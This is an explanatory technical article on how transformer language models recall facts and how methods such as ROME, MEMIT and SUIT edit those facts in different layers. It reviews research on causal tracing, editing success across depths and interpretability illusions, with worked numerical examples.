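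| Model | Early sublayers that mattered most for recall |
|---|---|
| Most GPT models | MLP |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MLP |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Attention |
| Most Qwen models | Attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MLP |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Both |

Early layers were important in all of these models, so the finding that recall begins well before the final layers seems to hold beyond GPT-2 and GPT-J. The emphasis on MLPs generalizes less well, as even two Llama models from the same generation differ in this respect.

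The results for attention don't necessarily mean that attention weights store the facts. At "Tower", the model needs attention to bring in information from the previous word, "Eiffel". If we block attention in the early layers, the MLPs may not receive a vector that identifies the subject, and recall will fail even if the MLPs store the fact. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could let the model combine the words of the name normally and block attention only afterwards.

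These models are also much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so it is uncertain whether the same layers matter in the larger ones. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) challenges the idea of a single region more directly. If the layers that retrieve a fact don't form one continuous block, according to the title, then "the middle layers" may be a better description of where recall happens on average than of where any one fact is recalled.

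## Editing the same fact in the weights of different layers

Meng and colleagues tested their account of factual recall by changing the weights they thought were responsible. If an MLP in a middle layer can store the Eiffel Tower's location, editing that MLP should make the model place the tower in Rome. The edit worked, but Hase and colleagues later found that such edits work almost as well in layers where causal tracing shows little sign of the fact.

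### How ROME rewrites one matrix

Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W, the second matrix of one MLP. W turns the activations of the MLP's neurons into the vector the MLP adds to the residual stream. The key k is the vector of all the neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is Wk. Geva and colleagues had earlier described each neuron as having its own key instead.

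ROME finds the key k* for "Eiffel Tower" by putting short random texts in front of the name, running the model on each, and averaging the neuron activations at "Tower". Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the name.

Next, ROME finds a value v*. It keeps all the weights fixed, replaces the MLP's output at "Tower" with a trial vector, and adjusts that vector until the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome". It also penalizes changes in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

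Finally, ROME calculates a new matrix that turns k* into exactly v*:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (C⁻¹k* · k*)

The added term is rank-one, meaning it is one column multiplied by one row. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which neurons tend to be active together. ROME uses C to change the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

Suppose the MLP has two neurons and the stream has two coordinates. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 2). The old output for k* is (1, 0), so Λ = (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and

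W′ = [1 0; 0 1] + [−1 0; 2 0] = [0 0; 2 1]

where semicolons separate the rows. The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 2), as intended. The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to k* and still gives (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to give (0.6, 0.8), now gives (0, 2) as well. If that key belonged to the Louvre, the edit would have moved the Louvre to Rome too.

C reduces this kind of spillover. Suppose that k* = (1, 1) and that other subjects often activate the second neuron strongly, so C = [1 0; 0 4]. Then C⁻¹k* = (1, 0.25), and a subject with the key (0, 1) receives 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent, of the change. If C were the identity, that subject would receive 50 percent. The spillover is smaller because the edit depends mainly on the first neuron, which other subjects activate less.

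In one test on GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. When given differently worded prompts, the edited model described him as a physician, and it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. Several other editing methods changed Millikan's field too. But Meng and colleagues' edited model also credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine, which the edit had not specified. They warn that edited models produce plausible but false claims like this one.

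Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at many layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they generalized best to new wordings at layer 18 of 48, close to the layers that causal tracing had highlighted. They saw this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. However, the editing and tracing results were both averages over many facts, so they don't show that the best layer for editing a particular fact is the one where tracing finds it.

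### Spreading an edit over several layers

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) extended the approach to thousands of facts at once. Its method, MEMIT, edits the MLPs of layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first searches for a residual stream vector at "Tower" after layer 8 that makes the model answer "Rome". The six MLPs must together produce the difference between this vector and the current one.

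MEMIT assigns a sixth of the change to layer 3 and edits that layer. It then runs the model again to measure how much of the change is still missing, and assigns a fifth of the remainder to layer 4. It continues this way through layer 8, which supplies the rest.

For example, suppose the vector after layer 8 is six units from its target, so layer 3 should write one unit. If the later layers pass this unit on unchanged, five remain and layer 4 should also write one. But if the later layers change their outputs in response, so that the vector moves 1.5 units toward the target in total, 4.5 remain and layer 4 should write 0.9.

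The two methods also calculate the new matrix differently. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME treats the new fact as an exact requirement, while MEMIT looks for the best compromise, in squared error, between the new facts and the old ones. If K contains the new keys, R the missing changes and C₀ the statistics of the old keys, MEMIT adds

RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

to the matrix. In the two-neuron example, with C₀ equal to the identity, this is half of ROME's change, so the key (1, 0) gives (0.5, 1) instead of (0, 2). The compromise is useful when thousands of new facts have overlapping keys and the model can't satisfy all of them exactly.

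Meng and colleagues used two methods, MEMIT and ROME, to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J. The model got 26.4 percent of these facts right before editing, 96.7 percent after MEMIT, and only 21.0 percent after ROME, which they applied one fact at a time. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0 percent before editing, 26.6 percent after MEMIT, and 0.9 percent after ROME.

MEMIT comes closer than ROME to testing whether different layers can write the same content, because it splits a single change to the residual stream across six layers. But after editing each layer, it recalculates the change still needed, and the edit to layer 8 supplies whatever is missing. MEMIT could therefore succeed even if the same vector had different effects when written at layer 3 and at layer 8. The six layers are also consecutive, so the results provide little evidence about layers that are far apart.

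### Editing 652 facts at nine depths

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it. They chose 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, so that there was something to trace in each case. They used ROME to edit each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28). One edit changed the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid to Sweden.

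For each fact and layer, "Does Localization Inform Editing?" compared the success of the edit with the tracing effect, which is how much of the right answer's probability returned when the MLP outputs around that layer were restored. For many facts, this effect was strongest outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. If the probability of "Sweden" goes from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 90 percent. The average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer they tested except the last.

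At layer 6, the correlation between the rewrite score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well for facts with larger tracing effects there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict from the layer, the tracing effect, or both. The R² was 0.947 for the layer alone, 0.016 for the tracing effect alone and 0.948 for both, so adding the tracing effect to the layer barely improved the prediction.

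Scores this close to 100 percent vary so little that the correlation with tracing could be low for that reason alone. The results for reworded prompts are more informative because success varied more from fact to fact. Tracing still predicted success poorly there, with an R² of 0.001 on its own, compared with 0.279 for the layer alone and 0.303 for both together.

Another possible explanation is that most facts are spread over many layers, so an edit at any layer changes part of the fact. To test this, Hase and colleagues selected the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The result hardly changed: the layer alone gave an R² of 0.927, and adding the tracing effects raised it to 0.929. They reached the same conclusion with a second set of facts, with GPT-2 XL, and with a localization method that sets activations to zero.

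### Why the last layer is different

Nearly all of the effect behind the layer's R² of 0.947 comes from the last layer, as we can work out from the prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report. The high R² is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that the choice of layer hardly matters.

When they predicted scores from the layer, the root mean squared error was 0.073. The unexplained variance was therefore 0.073², or about 0.0053, and since this was 5.3 percent of the total, the total variance was about 0.10. The layer accounted for about 0.095 of that. Now suppose the eight earlier layers had an average score of 0.98 and the last layer had an average of 0. The variance between layers would be

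(1/9) × (8/9) × 0.98² ≈ 0.095

which matches. The last layer's average score must therefore have been close to zero. The other eight layers all averaged more than 96 percent, so the differences between them can explain less than 1 percent of the variance.

This failure is not evidence about where the fact is stored, because we would expect it under both the direction view and the layer view. No attention sublayer comes after the last MLP to carry "Rome" from "Tower" to the end of the prompt.

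The success at layer 25 is more surprising, because only three attention sublayers remain after it and by then the model has normally copied much of what it needs from the subject. A plausible explanation is that ROME searches for whatever vector the remaining heads will copy, even if those heads normally contribute little to the fact.

Other measures suggest larger differences between layers. The R² of 0.279 for reworded prompts partly reflects the failure at the last layer, which rewording can't fix, so it doesn't show how much the other layers differ. For similar subjects whose answers should not change, the choice of layer had an R² of only 0.011. Hase and colleagues report that changing the layer mostly affected these scores and their essence score in opposite ways, with essence scores generally better at later layers.

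The essence score measures how much less probability the edited model assigns to five short texts about each subject, which the unedited model wrote from openings such as "The Eiffel Tower is a". Edits to later layers may score better because intermediate layers use the tower's location to work out its other properties. An early edit would then change the input to all of those layers, while a late edit would leave most of their results unchanged.

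But a low essence score doesn't always mean an edit has done damage. If the tower is now in Rome, a text that calls it a French landmark should become less likely. A late edit that changes the city but not the country, as in the earlier two-layer example, could also get a higher essence score than one that changes both.

### Other kinds of edit

Causal tracing restores a fact, which is a different task from replacing it. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other kinds of edit to see whether tracing predicted any of them better. They also tested other editing methods, including a form of fine-tuning that limits how much each weight can change. The table gives results for ROME and for this fine-tuning applied to five neighbouring layers. "Tracing adds" is the increase in R² when the prediction uses the tracing effect as well as the layer.

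| Task | Goal of the edit | ROME: layer alone | ROME: tracing adds | Fine-tuning: layer alone | Fine-tuning: tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Produce a chosen false answer | 0.947 | 0.001 | 0.775 | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 0.294 | 0.015 | 0.751 | 0.001 |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer less likely | 0.857 | 0.000 | 0.698 | 0.002 |
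| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more likely | 0.880 | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Produce the right answer although noise hides the subject | 0.422 | 0.003 | 0.634 | 0.032 |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which, like tracing, adds noise to the subject and tries to recover the right answer. Even then, tracing added only about 3 percentage points with fine-tuning and almost nothing with ROME. Hase and colleagues conclude that it is better to ignore tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

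For fact erasure, knowing the tracing effect didn't improve the predictions. This result is the most relevant to where knowledge is stored, because we would expect erasing an old fact to require changing the weights that hold it, whereas a new fact might be added anywhere. Perhaps tracing fails to find the weights that hold the old fact, or perhaps an edit elsewhere can suppress the answer without changing those weights.

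### A shared direction

On the direction view, these edits succeed because any MLP that responds to the tower can write "Rome" along the direction that later heads read. But ROME searches for a new v* for each layer it edits, so its success supports only a loose version of this view, in which the vectors can differ between layers. To test the strict version, in which the same direction works at every layer, researchers would have to take the v* from layer 5, rescale it to suit the size of the stream at layer 21, and make the MLP there write it.

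There is better evidence that changing the stream along very few directions is enough to edit a fact. *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) introduces SUIT, a method that lets each edit change the stream along only two directions. These changes should make the new answer more likely and the old one less likely. SUIT also removes the part of the key that many subjects share.

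The researchers made 1,000 edits in batches of 100 and compared SUIT with MEMIT and with AlphaEdit, a later method based on MEMIT and designed to protect existing knowledge. An edit counted as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction.

| Model | Method | New answer given (%) | New answer given to reworded prompts (%) | Answers about other subjects unharmed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
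| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 76.2 | 74.0 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | SUIT | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 92.0 | 90.4 | 35.8 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98.3 | 95.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-J | SUIT | 98.6 | 93.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 83.0 | 84.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 97.1 | 91.6 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SUIT | 99.5 | 86.8 | 74.4 |

The two directions don't correspond neatly to "Rome" and "Paris". In an edit that changed the developer of Chrome from Google to Apple, each direction raised the score of "Apple" and lowered that of "Google". SUIT finds new directions for every edit, so its success doesn't show that the model has one direction for "located in Rome" that works for every landmark.

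Most of the improvement for other subjects came from the key. In Llama 3, changing only the key calculation gave a score of 74.7 percent for other subjects, while restricting only the written vector to two directions gave 44.6 percent. The reason is the same as in the two-neuron example, where the edit spilled over to (0.6, 0.8) because that key overlapped with k*. For similar subjects, the shared part of the key produced 68 percent of MEMIT's effect at the first edited layer, measured by squared size, compared with 2 percent of SUIT's. A precise edit therefore depends on the key used to identify the subject as well as on the vector the layer writes.

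These results show that editing a few directions also works in models newer than GPT-J. But they compare methods rather than layers, so they don't show whether Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 can be edited at as many depths as GPT-J. That may not be possible, since Henry found that the choice of layer mattered more in Qwen than in older models.

### Overriding the old fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit works by overriding the other layers. If so, the fact may still be stored in particular layers whose contribution the edit outweighs.

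A calculation shows how little of the old fact an edit needs to remove. Suppose five MLPs each add 1 to the score of "Paris". We edit one of them so that it adds 8 to "Rome" instead. "Paris" still has a score of 4 from the other MLPs, but if these are the only two answers, softmax gives "Rome" a probability of

e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁴) ≈ 0.98

The edit looks nearly perfect, although four fifths of the original evidence for "Paris" remains. If another prompt adds 5 to the score of "Paris", for example by mentioning France, that score rises from 4 to 9, while the new answer's score stays at 8. The model then outputs "Paris" with a probability of 73 percent.

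Jiakuan Xie and colleagues called this kind of failure superficial editing in a 2025 ACL conference paper. They found that edited models could score almost perfectly on the usual editing tests and still be prone to giving the original answer. They traced the problem to the residual stream at the subject's last token in earlier layers and to certain attention heads in later layers. This fits the override explanation, because an edit to one MLP leaves other sources of the old answer in place.

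Hase and colleagues themselves objected to this explanation, arguing that it should matter where information enters the stream because shuffling a transformer's layers does great damage. This objection is weaker against ROME than it first seems, because ROME fits v* separately to each layer. At layer 21, it optimizes a vector for the last seven layers to use, and at layer 5, one for the last 23. Shuffling layers involves no such adjustment. The objection would be stronger against the claim that the same vector works at every layer.

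A single MLP could override the others by writing a larger vector along the direction they all use, or by writing along a different direction that later heads also read. The rewrite score would be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the layers share a direction.

### Dormant directions inside MLPs

A third explanation is that ROME creates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) arrived at this idea in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by studying subspace patching, which swaps activations along a chosen direction between two prompts.

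Suppose an MLP has two neurons, and its output matrix gives the first zero weight. The neuron activations are (−1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (1, 0) for the Colosseum. Only the first neuron distinguishes the two landmarks, and it can't affect the output, so this MLP doesn't help the model choose which city to name.

We patch the direction v = (0.71, 0.71). The Eiffel Tower's projection onto v is −0.71 and the Colosseum's is 0.71. To give the Eiffel Tower the Colosseum's projection, we add 1.41v, which is (1, 1), and get (0, 1). The second neuron is now active, and if its output vector favours "Rome", the model may output "Rome" as the tower's location. Copying all of the Colosseum's activations would have given (1, 0) and left the MLP's output unchanged, even though the patch makes it look as though v stores the location.

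In GPT-2 small, each MLP's 3,072 neuron activations pass through a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations can't affect the output. Many directions like the one in the example can therefore exist. Makelov and colleagues found one in the layer 8 MLP, using the sentences about John and Mary. Earlier work had concluded that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task.

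Patching the direction nevertheless reduced the difference between the scores of the right and wrong names by 46.7 percent. Removing the part of the direction that couldn't affect the output shrank that reduction to 13.5 percent. Copying all of the MLP's activations slightly increased the difference instead. In another test, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a stronger effect.

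*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* reports the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction inside an MLP could make the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The effect disappeared when the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero was removed, and copying all of the MLP's activations had a negligible effect.

The link to ROME comes from the algebra. If x is the list of neuron activations, a rank-one edit that adds abᵀ to the output matrix W changes the MLP's output by

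(b · x) a

while patching the direction v with activations x′ from another prompt changes it by

(v · x′ − v · x) Wv

Both the patch and ROME's edit add a multiple of one vector, and the multiple depends on the component of x along one direction. They are not fully equivalent because v has length one, which limits how large a change the patch can make. Makelov and colleagues therefore allowed v to have any length and set x′ to zero. For a wide range of middle layers in GPT-2 XL, they found a v that made this modified patch approximately equivalent to ROME's edit. Conversely, every misleading patch has a rank-one edit with the same effect at the patched token.

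ROME can therefore insert a fact into an MLP that hadn't stored one. The MLP's neurons only need to respond differently to the Eiffel Tower than to other subjects, and later layers need to be able to read what the edited matrix writes. Many layers meet both conditions. Makelov and colleagues use this to explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing didn't find them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, so a test based on that definition can reject good explanations. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated, though they think the examples have helped the field.

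The reply weakens the claim that such directions are necessarily false findings. It affects the explanation of ROME less, because the similarity between a rank-one edit and a one-dimensional patch follows from the formulas, whatever we call the directions. It is still unclear how often ROME works through a pathway that was really unused rather than one that already carried part of the fact.

Makelov and colleagues think that directions in the residual stream are less likely to mislead in this way. When they patched a direction in the stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the score difference fell by 140.7 percent, so on average the model scored the wrong name higher. The fall was still 127.5 percent when they kept only the part of the direction that the name-copying heads can read, so the effect didn't depend on a part those heads can't read. Every earlier component that affects the last token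 has to write to this stream, so no earlier information can bypass the patch at that token. An intervention on the stream is therefore better evidence about what the model uses than an equally successful one inside an MLP.

The three explanations concern different steps and could all be true. An MLP that never held the location could write "Rome" through a new pathway, along a direction that later heads already read, and strongly enough to override the layers that still write "Paris". Successful edits at many layers don't show which of these steps the model relied on.

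### Questions that miss the edit

An edit can also fail when a prompt asks for the fact in reverse. Meng and colleagues note that MEMIT has to handle a fact and its reverse separately. This is because an edit for "The Eiffel Tower is located in" takes effect when the MLP receives the key for "Eiffel Tower". The prompt "The most famous iron tower in Rome is the" doesn't contain that name, so the edited matrix receives a different key and the edit may have almost no effect.

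The edit therefore links the subject to its new location but not the reverse. Chughtai and colleagues gave a similar explanation for models that learn "A is B" but can't complete "B is A".

Edits also often fail to change facts that follow from the new one. Makelov and colleagues cite two 2023 papers that found this, by Cohen and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model should also name Italy as the tower's country. A test needs a fact that changes with the edit, such as the country or the nearest river. The currency for buying a ticket wouldn't work, because both cities use the euro.

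The depth of the edit may explain some of these failures. If we edit layer 6 and then ask about "the city where the tallest structure built by Gustave Eiffel's company stands", the model first has to identify the structure as the Eiffel Tower. In the two-step questions that Biran and colleagues studied in Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name became readable around layer 9 on average. If the same happened here, the edited MLP would run before the stream represented the tower, so later layers would supply the old location or none.

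An edit at layer 12 would come late enough in this case. But ROME calculates its key from texts that contain the subject's name, and the stream may differ when the model has inferred the subject from a description. An early edit has an advantage for questions about consequences, because more layers can still use the new location. So no single depth is best for every question, even if edits at every depth give the same answer to the original prompt.

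### Editing random locations

Researchers often edit a part of a model to confirm that it holds some piece of knowledge. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* tested this practice on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had used probes to choose the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a vector to the output of each chosen head made the model's answers more truthful.

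When the vectors came from the difference between average activations for true and false answers, the chosen heads worked much better than random sets of 16. The researchers then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training small changes to the heads' output weights to favour true answers over false ones. With these edits, the chosen heads and many of the random sets did about as well as training the whole model in the same way.

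Editing fewer heads didn't bring the difference back. The researchers trained edits at 24 single heads picked at random, and the edits at five of them worked as well as training the whole model. None of the five had high probe accuracy. The original heads had seemed important partly because the simpler editing method worked poorly elsewhere.

The experiment concerns truthfulness and attention heads, so its figures don't apply directly to facts in MLPs, but the same problem affects the evidence from ROME. ROME succeeds 99 percent of the time at layer 6, but it also scores above 96 percent at seven other layers, which a test of layer 6 alone would have missed. A high score at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stores the facts, since a sufficiently good search can find an edit that works in a place the model doesn't normally use.

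Editing the heads chosen by the probes still changed the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers slightly more than editing random heads did, although it had no more effect on the text the model wrote. The chosen heads may therefore have some connection to how the model rates given answers.
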